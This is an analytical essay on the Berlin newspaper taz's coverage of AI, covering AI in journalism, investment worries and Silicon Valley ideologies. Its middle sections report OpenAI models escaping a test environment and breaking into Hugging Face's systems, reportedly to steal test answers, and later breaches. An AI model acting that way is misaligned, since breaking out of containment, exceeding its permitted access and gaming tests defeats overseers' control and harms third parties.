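# How the Berlin newspaper taz covers artificial intelligence and the ideologies of the tech industry

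## What is taz, and who writes about AI in it?

*Die tageszeitung*, or taz for short, is a German daily newspaper based in Berlin. People from the West German left founded it in 1978 as an alternative to the established press, and daily printing began the next year. Its politics are left-wing and green, with roots in the environmental and feminist movements of that time. It has mostly been close to the Green party, though it criticised the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that governed Germany from 1998 to 2005. Barbara Junge, Ulrike Winkelmann and Katrin Gottschalk are its editors-in-chief. In 2026 the paper regularly covers artificial intelligence, including court rulings on AI music and AI companies' warnings about their own products.

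A cooperative of readers has owned taz since 1992. In October 2026 taz put the number of owners at more than 26,000. Anyone can read taz.de for free, but the paper asks readers for a voluntary contribution of five euros or more through a scheme called *taz zahl ich* (roughly "taz, I'm paying"). In its members' magazine, taz (2025) celebrated passing 40,000 contributors. The appeal for contributions above Schulze's *Grünen-Parteitag debattiert über KI* (2026), a news report of 6 December 2026 from a Green party conference, put the number at over 52,300. The paper also sells subscriptions.

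On 17 October 2025, after 46 years, taz stopped printing its weekday edition and now publishes it only as an e-paper. It was the first national daily in Germany to do so. The Saturday edition, the *wochentaz*, is still printed. The publisher called the move *Seitenwende*, which means a turning of the page and is a pun on the German word for the turn of an era. The cooperative's members accepted the change "after lively debate", taz reported. A year later, Riedel (2026) wrote in *1 Jahr Seitenwende* that more than 86 percent of readers had stayed.

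### Where the AI articles are

The website taz.de has no technology section. Its three internet subsections belong to different parts of the site. Netzpolitik (internet policy) is under politics, Netzökonomie (internet economy) is under "Öko", which covers both economics and ecology, and Netzkultur (internet culture) is under culture. AI articles also run under media, debate and columns.

taz's choice of section for an AI article can look arbitrary. Within one week of June 2026, it ran three opinion pieces on AI in journalism in three different sections. Ann-Kathrin Leclere's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Journalismus* (2026) appeared under debate, Barbara Junge's *KI und Journalismus* (2026) under German politics, and Adrian Lobe's *KI und Journalismus* (2026) under media. The title that Junge's and Lobe's pieces share is a kicker, the short phrase taz puts before a headline. Junge's headline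 is "Ist da wer?" ("Anyone there?") and Lobe's is "Endlich ich!" ("Me at last!"). All three pieces link to a topic page, *Schwerpunkt Künstliche Intelligenz*, which gathers AI pieces from across the site. ChatGPT has its own topic page.

A count from three such taz lists gives a rough idea of the mix of genres, using taz's own labels. Twenty entries come from an archive list, twenty from the ChatGPT page, and twenty from a second archive list, which covers June and July and includes topics other than AI. Together the entries run from 29 January to 1 October 2026. Six appear on two lists, which leaves 54 separate items.

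| Label in taz | What it means | Items |
|---|---|---|
| "Von" (by) and a name, or no byline | news report, explainer or feature | 30 |
| Kommentar | signed opinion on a news event | 8 |
| Interview | conversation with one person | 7 |
| Kolumne | regular personal column | 3 |
| Gastkommentar | opinion by an outside author | 2 |
| Essay | long argued piece, by staff or guests | 2 |
| Seite 1 | front page | 2 |

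Fifteen of the 54 items are openly opinion pieces. The true share is probably higher, because some pieces with a plain byline also argue a case. Ambros Waibel's *KI und Journalismus* (2026), for example, has the headline "Selbst schuld" ("Your own fault"). The sample is also skewed toward June 2026, which accounts for 21 items, and a few items have nothing to do with AI (two are about cash in Swedish shops).

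taz has firm views on big technology companies, but its AI coverage includes a wide range of subjects. Christian Rath reported on a Munich court that ordered the AI music firm Suno to pay damages to artists. Philipp Brandstädter wrote about universities that have no clear rules for language models in exams, Michael Braun about Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical and its mistrust of AI, and Linn Bertelsmeier about an AI workshop in Hamburg for people over 60. The paper also ran an interview on AI in cattle farming. Its front page of 14 September 2026 carried the line "There is still human intelligence" and set apocalyptic warnings about a loss of control over AI beside street protests against the far right. Eight of the 54 items deal with AI in journalism, counting an article on software that detects machine-written text.

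A list of taz essays and features from 2025 includes only a handful of AI pieces, too few for a meaningful tally, but they cover a similar range of subjects. Udo Kords argued that people who hand their thinking to ChatGPT lose something that lets them grow. Johanna Schmidt wrote about the 20,000 AI-generated songs that people were uploading every day at the time. Benno Stieber visited an exhibition on the German Peasants' War where AI avatars spoke to visitors, and found that it worked surprisingly well.

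### The writers

Svenja Bergt has the most bylines in the sample, with six, including one she shared and one on an article about Swedish cash. In 2026 she explained a privacy-focused chatbot in question-and-answer form, interviewed a researcher about whether chatbots make their users stupid, and wrote opinion pieces on the US government's move to shut foreigners out of powerful models and on a cyberattack by an AI system. Raoul Spada mostly writes reports, on subjects including the federal cabinet's economic hopes for AI, a study of open models (ones that anyone can download and run) and, with Bergt and Jonas Waack, the resources that AI consumes.

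Klaudia Lagozinski has written about AI summaries displacing ordinary web search. *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz* (Lagozinski, 2026) reports on AI companies' calls for a slower pace and experts' suspicion that the companies had motives other than altruism. Johannes Drosdowski interviewed the writer Katharina Nocun about the US government's AI-generated propaganda videos. In September, in *KI macht wieder Sachen*, Drosdowski (2026) discussed safety problems that OpenAI had disclosed and asked who is responsible for them.

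Besides these four, many columnists and guests write about AI, and much of the sharper language comes from them. Ulrike Herrmann asks in her economics column, *Cash & Crash*, what happens if the AI investment bubble bursts. Fabian Schroer has wondered in his column, *Freidrehen*, why the AI company Anthropic warns against its own chatbot. Outside authors write guest comments and some of the essays, including several on the ideas behind Silicon Valley.

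None of them speaks for the paper, and they disagree with each other. In the essay *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Engeler (2026) calls AI incompatible with emancipated and free societies and says its makers intended it to be. Eight days later, Detlef Diederichsen devoted his music column to why the guitarist Pat Metheny sees AI in music rather positively.

Two worries recur in these articles and in the wider AI debate. One is existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects, for example because people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. The other is the harm AI is already doing to people who lose work to it or live under automated surveillance, to artists whose songs companies use without paying, and to the climate. Many people hold both worries, but the two compete for attention, and some taz writers take sides. Sander (2026), in *Ja, KI wird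 uns alle töten. Aber anders, als du denkst*, dismisses the extinction claim as ridiculous and calls the real threat far more immediate. In *Gefahren von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Winkelmann (2026), one of the three editors-in-chief, treats the warnings as a reason for legal regulation, asks who is liable if AI wants to kill us, and complains that the state regulates every egg boiler but treats AI differently.

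### The argument over taz's own use of AI

taz itself uses AI in at least one audible way. Synthetic versions of the voices of two editors, Doris Akrap and Bernd Pickert, read out every text in the app and the e-paper, as taz told its readers in 2025. The quarrel is about writing.

The media scholar Stephan Weichert warned in a taz essay of 10 May 2026, headlined "A monster called artificial intelligence", that media workers who use AI are digging their own grave. He called on them to rescue critical judgement and credibility. In October 2025 he had argued in the paper that there is no such thing as artificial intelligence, and that a debate which swings between promises of salvation and fear of losing control reveals a good deal about society's anxieties and longings.

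Five weeks after the May essay, the debate turned to a specific case. Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, editor-at-large of the Berlin daily *Tagesspiegel*, had used AI for several opinion pieces without telling readers. Leclere, a media editor at taz, called this plainly wrong in her comment of 15 June and wrote that journalists who generate their texts are abolishing themselves. She also argued that the temptation has structural causes and needs structural remedies, beyond blaming one man or using software to catch offenders. A day later Niewendick (2026), in *KI und die neuen Grenzen im Journalismus*, warned that secret AI texts endanger trust in journalism as a whole. Waibel wrote about the business, arguing that AI is hitting journalism the way the electric car hit the combustion engine, and that the equivalent of a fuel subsidy will not save the trade.

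Junge's essay of 20 June is the closest thing to a statement from the paper's leadership. She promises to explain how taz wants to deal with AI, and begins by asking readers whether they can tell if a person or a machine is writing. Some of her colleagues believe they could tell from how a text flows and how its thoughts connect. Junge would like to believe this too, but she doesn't. She writes that AI, given the right instructions, can imitate feeling and thought and produce intelligent analysis, even a thoughtful taz essay on AI in journalism. She thinks it does this well enough that more and more media will use it. She concludes that readers "simply have to trust" that people make taz, and that these people want a public sphere that does not depend on the profit expectations of big publishers.

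Her premise is sound. On the same day, in an article listed at taz, Spada asked how far anyone can rely on detection programs such as Pangram. If neither style nor software settles who wrote a text, something outside the text has to. Her conclusion is weaker, because a dishonest paper would offer the same assurance. Cooperative ownership gives her conclusion some support, since reader-owners who pay for human journalism have little reason to want it replaced. By contrast, *Schweizer Medienkonzern Tamedia entlässt Journalisten und setzt immer mehr auf KI* (Bueb, 2026) describes a Swiss publisher that is laying off many journalists while relying more and more on AI. Ownership does much less against a single writer with a deadline and a chatbot, which was the problem at *Tagesspiegel*. Clear labelling rules and a penalty for breaking them would help more there than trust.

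Lobe, writing two days after Junge, was more relaxed. He discussed two further cases: an AI-generated article by Mario Voigt, the premier of the state of Thuringia, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and an AI-generated reply by Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, in *Welt am Sonntag*. Lobe attributes the outrage to writers' wounded pride, because anyone can now produce a leading article without having gone to university or journalism school. He calls language models only statistics programs, yet says they are very good at simulating balanced debate. For him, real journalism goes beyond that and begins with the courage to be individual. This reverses Weichert's warning, because it implies that if machines can do the routine commentary, writers lose only work that was replaceable anyway. That position suits an essayist with a recognisable voice better than a reporter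 whose job is the routine work.

The sharpest reply to the taz critics came from Viol (2026) in *Der Geist in der Maschine*, an article in the left-wing Berlin weekly *Jungle World*. He accepts Leclere's main point, that journalists attack the basis of their own profession when they leave the checking, weighing and interpreting of facts to machines. But he objects to her alternative, "real" journalism by real people, arguing that human authorship guarantees neither quality nor truth. His example is a Bavarian public television report about a shop for Islamic "modest fashion", in which the owner compares women to mobile phones and their clothing to a protective case. The reporters let the remark pass, and Viol notes that ChatGPT does produce the criticism they left out. He adds that if so many AI-written opinion pieces could get into print, perhaps stock phrases had replaced independent thought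 in newspaper commentary long before. He also argues that people who ask whether the author is real have stopped asking whether the text is true, a habit he associates with populism.

Viol is right that being human does not make a commentator careful, though one television report cannot show that machines judge better than people, and he does not claim it does. But his test leaves out responsibility. Casdorff's readers had every reason to think he had written the text published under his name, and they would have been misled even if it had been well written.

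In the summer, taz published *KI und Journalismus* (Schmitz, 2026), in which the young journalists Ekko Finschow and Marleen Schmitz describe a generation for whom AI is part of daily life whether they like it or not. The two also see scepticism growing. In *Eine Zeitung aus Italien veröffentlicht seit 2025 KI-generierte Texte*, published the same summer, Waibel (2026) lets the editor of the Italian daily *Il Foglio* explain why he openly prints AI-generated articles in his paper.

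The dispute reached the owners on 19 September, when the cooperative held its annual assembly in a hall and online. Members had received instructions on digital voting (taz, 2026). The paper's leadership presented its ideas for the future, and someone at the assembly criticised them on AI. In his report for taz of 25 September, headlined "The future of taz is contestable", Pascal Maier calls the critic a *taz-Urgestein*, one of the paper's old hands.

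The two sides are closer on some uses of AI than their language suggests. Junge treats AI as something taz must find a way of dealing with, and vouches for human authors. According to Viol, Leclere objects to machines that check and weigh facts or write opinion, which would not cover the synthetic reading voices. Weichert warns more broadly against media workers' use of AI in general. A newsroom has to decide every day about uses that fall between these positions, such as transcribing an interview, translating a document or shortening an agency report.

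## What do taz writers make of AI hype and of warnings from AI companies?

While taz's editors and owners argued about chatbots in the newsroom, its commentators had security breaches by OpenAI's models to discuss. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that two of its most capable models had got out of an internal test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. In September OpenAI disclosed new breaches. It had tightened its test environments after the first attacks, but a new model still caused problems, taz's *Probleme bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) reported. Two weeks before that report, large American AI companies had said they were ready to slow down.

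Most of the taz writers who commented were suspicious of how companies and the media told this story, but fewer doubted that there was a danger.

### Fear as advertising

Svenja Bergt's first comment, *Nach Cyber-Angriff von KI* (Bergt, 2026), went online on 22 July under the headline "Horror scenarios are good for the industry", about two and a half hours after the paper's first news report. In it, she divides AI news into two kinds: marshmallow-sweet stories, like the one about a cuddly virtual koala that helps tourists plan a holiday in Australia, and thrillers, in which an AI gets onto the internet during a test and starts a cyberattack. Three days later, in *KI startet Cyberangriff*, Bergt (2026) argued that the excitement suits the big technology companies because it carries a message they welcome: "We are powerful."

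When a company reports that its model did something dangerous, it also shows what the model can do, and customers, governments and investors pay for capability. OpenAI had investors to consider in May 2026, when Sebastian Moll wrote in taz that the failure of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company's co-founder Sam Altman had cleared the way for the largest stock market listing in history.

Bergt takes the danger itself seriously. She distinguishes the real attack on one software platform from the power cuts and collapsing civilisations that a film would add. She also grants that AI brings current and foreseeable dangers that society urgently needs to solve. Her headline, "Not yet Skynet, but creepy all the same", refers to the AI that subjugates humanity in the *Terminator* films.

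Other columnists in the paper sounded more worried. Fabian Schroer wrote on 16 June, five weeks before the attack became public, that AI is a powerful tool and will become a security risk. His question about Anthropic's warnings comes from the same column, so he was both suspicious and worried. Diez (2026) wrote in *Macht der künstlichen Intelligenz*, a column of 3 September, that the attack by OpenAI's bots should worry us.

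Critics outside the paper objected to the cynical reading. In *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), the German technology blogger Marcel Weiß (2026) argued that cynical interpretations distract people from looking seriously at the risks of AI, and called it unbelievable that anyone had to say such obvious things. He quoted Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and thinks some people will believe almost anything "as long as the story sounds cynical". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained similarly that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. Its author discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic, the kind of interest Bergt tells readers to watch for.

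Weiß is right at least that the attack was not a stunt. According to NPR, Hugging Face, the victim, reported an intrusion the week before OpenAI came forward and already suspected an AI agent acting on its own. That earlier report matters because taz's first news report relied on OpenAI's account, and the investigative journalist Ronan Farrow, whom the paper had interviewed in May, considers Altman a master of deception. The attack was also poor advertising for OpenAI, since California sued the company over it in November, as taz's *Unabsichtlicher Hackerangriff* (2026) reported.

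Bergt argues that the excitement is useful to the industry. She does not allege a stunt, and a real accident can be useful too. But little follows from her argument. A locksmith who warns about burglars in order to sell locks can still be right about the burglars. A reader who knows only that a company gains from a warning still has to find out whether the warning is true.

Some people who have no AI model to sell also warn about AI. Steve Newman, who helped create Google Docs and now studies AI at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, saw the July attack as a "warning shot", according to stol.it's *Mehr als beunruhigend*. The security expert Bruce Schneier reached a similar view in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak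 freely about AI's dangers. They all have interests of their own, since institutes need donors and authors need readers, but so do newspapers, whose trade AI threatens. If a motive were enough to discredit a claim, it would also discredit taz's criticism of AI in journalism.

Bergt's argument is stronger as a point about politics, which is how Kate Klonick (2026) makes it in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, on the American law and security site Lawfare. For Klonick, the real lesson of the breach is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. This can happen even if a company's warning is entirely true. Officials who picture a runaway superintelligence may restrict who can use powerful models and forget to ask how well a company secures its own test computers. Such restrictions were already in the news in June, when the US government wanted to shut foreigners out of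 powerful AI. In a taz comment headlined "A warning with good timing", Bergt urged Europe to take that move very seriously.

### Who answers for a machine that acts alone?

In *OpenAIs autonomer KI-Angriff*, a comment of 24 July, Selina Hellfritsch (2026) instead criticises the first excited media reports, which said the AI had "broken out" and taken on a life of its own. She says this distorts the picture by suggesting that people no longer have any influence over what AI systems do, when people program these systems and give them their tasks. She writes that Silicon Valley looks at the attack with fascination, and that the blame lies with the developers.

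Her own paper had used the same language. Two days earlier, taz had reported in a standfirst that OpenAI's prototypes had "broken out" of a test environment, and in the headline that the AI had hacked "independently". Even Hellfritsch's comment runs under the kicker "OpenAI's autonomous AI attack". By September someone at taz seems to have reconsidered this language. Drosdowski's comment on the new breaches first appeared as "A breakout to order", with a standfirst in which the AI model laughs at its lack of internet access. In a later version the laugh is gone and "breakout" is in quotation marks, but the question of who is responsible remains.

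Hellfritsch also has support from Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB. Dooms was responding to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had read the technical reports on the incident and described three successive "AI civilisations" with secret messages and self-sacrifice. She called this a clever move that won him enormous visibility, and said OpenAI had encouraged describing the AI in human terms.

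Hellfritsch is right about responsibility, though "programmed" is a poor word for how a model gets its behaviour. Engineers write the code that trains a model, but its behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from line-by-line instructions, and it can take steps that nobody chose or foresaw. The developers are still responsible, just as a dog owner who leaves the gate open is responsible if the dog bites a neighbour. OpenAI built the models, chose to test how well they could attack computer systems, and built the test environment that failed to contain them. Developers have a greater responsibility to other people when their systems can do more without instructions.

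California seems to see it this way. The kicker on taz's report of the lawsuit is "Unintentional hacking attack", and the state is suing the company all the same. Talk of rogue machines has not hidden OpenAI from the lawyers, at least. (What European law asks of developers is a separate matter.)

The comment is less convincing where it reassures. Hellfritsch begins by asking whether AI systems now launch attacks by themselves and leave us defenceless, and answers "Not quite". The events of September make that answer harder to defend. OpenAI knew about the problem and had every reason to fix it, but failed to prevent new breaches. Either its engineers were careless again or very capable models are hard to contain, and neither explanation is reassuring. Drosdowski wrote "At last!" in response to OpenAI's subsequent decision to stop testing its most powerful models, at least for the time being.

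### The calls for a slowdown

On 13 September taz carried a report by the news agency dpa that large American AI companies, after the shock of the hacking attacks, said they were prepared to slow the technology's development. The agency noted that people had been calling for this for years and that some AI entrepreneurs were now taking first steps. On the same day Marie Kilg remarked on how suddenly the outcry had come. *Risiken und Regulierung von KI* (Kilg, 2026), headlined "Human-coded crisis", points out that the debate about the dangers of uncontrolled systems is nothing new for humanity.

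Lagozinski's report on the experts who doubted the companies' altruism appeared a day later, headlined "Deceleration with ulterior motives". Her first sentence links to a taz article about OpenAI's decision to postpone its stock market listing, which had seemed unstoppable in May. On 19 September, taz's *Welle der KI-Furcht* (2026), headlined "The AI house of cards", asked whether readers should now panic.

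A company can gain from a slowdown in several ways. If all companies stop at once, the leading ones keep their advantage. Raoul Spada had reported in taz on 18 July that the lead of OpenAI and its peers over open models was shrinking, which gave them a reason to want a pause. A pause also saves money and gives a company a respectable reason to delay its next product after an embarrassing accident.

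But a sincere company would behave in much the same way. If it stopped alone, less careful rivals would overtake it, so it too would ask for a slowdown that binds everyone. Observers can therefore learn very little about a company's motive from the request. They can learn more from what the company accepts for itself, for example whether it lets outsiders inspect its models or agrees to a limit it cannot lift on its own. OpenAI gave something up when it halted its tests in September, which counts in its favour. However, it did so under pressure after a second round of security failures, and the halt is open-ended, with OpenAI itself deciding when it ends.

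Distrust of AI companies is a poor argument against slowing down AI development. If the experts are right that the companies are not acting out of altruism, that is a reason to want a slowdown on terms the companies did not set.

### Extinction and the nearer dangers

Lalon Sander's column of 3 October, with the kicker "Anthropic's diversionary manoeuvre", is the most combative of these pieces. Sander attributes the extinction claim to "tech bros" and finds it ridiculous. He thinks the real threat is closer at hand. He opens with the scene in *The Matrix* in which a computer program lectures a human prisoner about how humans spread, use up an area's resources and move on. In the film, humans lost the war against the machines long ago, but Sander writes that in the real world this confrontation is still to come.

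Luise Strothmann (2026) had made a related argument a month earlier in *Ist eine KI schlauer als ein Mensch?*. She argued that even asking whether an AI is smarter than a human is a dangerous distraction, and that the fight for the natural foundations of life needs a different yardstick. Judith Simon, a professor of IT ethics, gave a calmer version in *IT-Ethik-Professorin über KI*, an interview with Bergt (2026) for taz on 12 October. Asked whether people had to see AI as a danger on the scale of the climate crisis or war, Simon said she found this hard to quantify. She said AI is a danger, though in a different way from how people usually present it. She observed that public discussion concentrates on frontier models, the most capable systems of the moment.

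People who take existential risk seriously would answer Sander that the word "ridiculous" doesn't address their argument. University professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most tasks. Nobody knows how to ensure that training gives such a system the goals its makers intended. A system with other goals has reason to resist correction and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. If it is capable enough, people may be unable to stop it.

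The July attack is fairly good evidence that the early steps of this argument describe something real, but weak evidence for its conclusion about extinction. According to Platformer, the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test they were taking, so they pursued a goal in a way their makers had tried to prevent. The incident involved no wish to harm anyone, and people detected it. Sander would need to say which step of the argument fails. Many critics think the last one does, because a machine that cheats in a test is very far from being able to defeat all of humanity.

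Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from other dangers of AI. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and disinformation. Participants in all groups worried more about the immediate harms.

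This counts against Sander and Strothmann's argument as it applies to the public. It is weaker evidence about parliaments and newsrooms, where time and space are limited and work on superintelligence takes time away from subjects like surveillance software. taz shows little sign of such crowding out. In the ten weeks after the July attack, it still covered the Munich ruling on AI music, AI in cattle farming and the confusion over university exams. But a left-wing paper with a strong interest in labour and copyright may be unusually likely to keep covering such topics.

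### Little revolution, large bubble?

Some taz writers also doubt that AI is as powerful or as profitable as its makers promise. On 6 August 2025 the columnist Elya Maurice Conrad gave reasons for no longer being afraid of AI. People say it will completely change all our lives, Conrad wrote, but there was little sign of that revolution yet. That October Valérie Catil listed things chatbots could not do, including screaming, counting to a million and naming every cheese in the world.

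Conrad's remark was a fair description of daily life in the summer of 2025 but a poor guide to what was coming. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch (2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

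Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

Measurements of productivity give Conrad more support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later reversed did not rise. But a rise in code changes does not mean an equal rise in software that people use. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match.

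The observation that there was "not much to be felt" was about effects, and it has held up better than the conclusion that there was nothing to fear. Effects on daily life arrive late and unevenly. A model can break into another company's computers without affecting anyone's daily life, and this happened less than a year after the column. taz readers may have had trouble following the change in capability. The paper's ChatGPT topic page has about twenty entries for 2026 up to late July. They cover several lawsuits and a survey on young people who confide in chatbots, but none is about mathematics. The page is only part of what taz publishes.

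Ulrike Herrmann is sceptical about investment in AI. In her taz economics column of 21 February 2026, she called it a bet with an open outcome and wrote that a stock market crash would have quite different consequences from the last US financial crisis. AI's technical successes do not guarantee that investors will profit. The internet worked too, but investors in internet companies lost fortunes when share prices collapsed in 2000. *Der KI-Investitionsboom* (Bales 2026), a paper from the research department of the German state development bank KfW, examines whether earnings from AI will cover the investment. It estimates what future extra earnings are worth today, under varying assumptions, and compares this with the sums that companies are investing.

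Nine months after Herrmann's column, the Bank of England backed her worry. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures and dependent on AI delivering the expected profits. But the bank was most concerned about debt. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the bank found AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

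Debt matters for Herrmann's comparison with the last financial crisis. When companies pay for data centres out of their profits or by selling shares, a crash mostly hurts the shareholders. When they borrow, the losses can spread to the lenders, and if nobody knows who has lent to whom, lenders may stop trusting each other, as banks did in 2008. The more the AI boom relies on credit, the more its crash would resemble that one. In June, Herrmann wrote that the plunge in the shares of Elon Musk's company SpaceX would be harmless if it hit only millionaires, but she asked what would happen to small investors. Losses on bonds can affect even more people, because pension funds and insurers hold bonds on behalf of people who have never bought a technology share.

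## How does taz treat longtermism, effective altruism and other Silicon Valley ideologies?

Several taz writers look beyond share prices and bonds and explain what AI companies do partly by the beliefs of the people who run and finance them. They write mostly about "tech oligarchs" and their hostility to the state. They hardly ever name effective altruism or longtermism, two schools of thought that critics elsewhere blame for the race to build ever more powerful AI.

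### The ideas and the charge against them

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that people in rich countries should help the poor however far away they live. Almost four decades later, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill built the movement on this idea. It compared charities by how much good they do with each donation, and at first it concentrated on poverty in the global South and on animals in factory farms. It also had a more speculative side, which MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and to early research on AI in Berkeley, California.

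Longtermism, which grew out of that side, is the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time. In *Three Sentences That Could Change the World*, MacAskill (2022) bases it on the claims that future people matter, that there may be very many of them and that people today can improve their lives. *The Case for Longtermism* asks readers to imagine living every human life so far, one after another. This would take about four trillion years, a tenth of them as a hunter-gatherer and more than one percent with malaria or smallpox. Someone who lived all these lives would care about each of them, whenever it took place, and MacAskill wants people to care about future lives in the same way.

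So far, none of this puts extinction first. Someone who agrees with MacAskill up to this point might simply want to cut carbon emissions or store nuclear waste more carefully. The case for giving priority to extinction needs further premises:

1. Most effects of what people do today fade over the centuries, but extinction is permanent.
2. It is a loss if a happy life never begins. Many people disagree, because they care about how well people live and not about how many people there are. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality, and longtermists typically reject it.
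3. A small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than the certainty of a smaller one.
4. The risk of extinction is unusually high at present, and people can lower it.

The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted ten million years. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 500 million lives on average, far more than a project that is certain to save a million people today. Bostrom has used much larger numbers because he includes people living in space and people who exist only as computer simulations. Ord and MacAskill consider AI and engineered pathogens the most likely causes of extinction, which is why effective altruism, which began by fighting poverty, came to fund AI research.

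Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. Its last three letters stand for effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* briefly defines the others. Transhumanists want to enhance human beings with technology, for example so that people can live indefinitely. Extropians and cosmists want to settle space and create minds very different from ours. Singularitarians expect an AI that surpasses humans soon. Rationalists belong to a community, founded by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better and make better decisions.

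Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas form one bundle, which has roots in eugenics and drives the race towards artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do most things people can. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022), Gebru had already accused effective altruism of steering AI research and starting a race to spread harmful systems. Torres goes further in an interview with the American socialist magazine Jacobin (2025), attributing "human extinctionist preferences" to many Silicon Valley leaders because they look forward to a future in which digital beings replace biological humans.

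### The schools that taz leaves out

Searches of taz for longtermism, effective altruism and TESCREAL, and for Torres, MacAskill and the movement's disgraced donor Sam Bankman-Fried, find only one text that names any of them, though search engines cover only part of the paper's archive and there may be others. The text praises MacAskill's earlier book *Doing Good Better* and is quoted on a promotional page, *Neue Technologien, Umgang mit Krisen, Werte*, which the Berlin weekly der Freitag published together with MacAskill's German publisher. The taz writer calls doing good a revolution and promises that anyone who has read the book can decisively improve the world, adding, "And that is no joke." Publishers choose the most favorable lines for promotion, and the book is about effective giving, so the quotation doesn't show that anyone at taz approved of longtermism.

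Other European media do name these schools. *Missing Link*, a long article from the German technology site heise online, explains the acronym TESCREAL and applies it to Elon Musk. *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) introduces effective altruism to French readers as the most influential and least known philosophy of the AI revolution. The German site netzpolitik.org published Esther Menhard's interview with Torres, *An odd and peculiar ideology*, before either of these, on 30 April 2023. Torres warns in the interview that longtermism makes every disaster short of extinction, including climate change, look trivial, and that believers could come to justify mass violence with the promise of utopia.

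### Oligarchs, narcissists and Luddites

taz writers are more interested in political power. The oldest ideology they discuss is technolibertarianism, the belief that technology and markets should develop without interference from the state. Baumgärtel (2026), in *Buch „Cyberselfish“ über den Silicon Valley*, an article of 13 November in the books section, presents a new edition of Paulina Borsook's *Cyberselfish*. In this book from 2000, Borsook attacked the world view of the young founders who were turning the internet into a marketplace. It made her unwelcome in the industry and ended her career as a journalist, and she later referred to it only as "That Goddamned Book". Baumgärtel finds her analysis clear-sighted.

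In the headline, taz accuses the technolibertarians of opposing the state to which they owe their wealth. History supports this, since the US military paid for the network from which the internet grew. The accusation is a good answer to founders who think they owe their success to nobody, but a weaker argument for any particular regulation, because a company that owes a great deal to public research can still be right that a certain law is bad.

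The philosopher Anna-Verena Nosthoff criticises more than the tech industry's hostility to the state. In Joel Schmidt's article of 22 March 2026, she doubts the tech oligarchs' promises and sees pure ideology behind them. The headline, a quotation that reads "Silicon Valley is coming into its own", suggests that the industry is now showing openly what it has long been.

The emphasis is different in *Quinn Slobodian über Trump und Big Tech* (Moll, 30 October 2026), where the historian Quinn Slobodian thinks that the American tech giants have merged with Trump's state but that this could soon reverse. The two views are partly compatible but lead to different expectations. If the companies support Trump out of conviction, they will probably continue when he is weak, whereas if they want contracts and lenient regulators, they will look for new allies. Their behaviour after the midterm elections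 of November 2026 will be better evidence of their motives than their founders' writings.

Some of the other subjects taz covers are openly anti-democratic. In *Warum lieben Peter Thiel und andere Tech-Bros den Blogger Curtis Yarvin*, published on 28 September, Voigt (2026) asks what the investor Peter Thiel and others see in Yarvin, who wants a single ruler to run the state like a company. Voigt counts post-libertarians and fascists among Yarvin's fans. Yarvin's ideas are not part of TESCREAL, and longtermists have no particular reason to share them.

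taz's *Essay zu Tech-Narzissmus* (2026), dated 4 November, comes closest to longtermism without using the word. It appeared on the pages of taz FUTURZWEI, a magazine from the same publisher, and has no byline at the head of the page. The essay describes Thiel, Musk and Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, as "tech narcissists" who think beyond space and time and want omnipotence where others want power. The illustration is William Blake's picture of God at the creation, and the caption calls it the narcissists' image of themselves.

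That may be a fair portrait of three very rich men, but calling them narcissists describes their character and explains little about what they want to do. People who plan nuclear waste repositories also have to think about the distant future, as does anyone who worries about the climate in 2200, so doing so is not a sign of megalomania.

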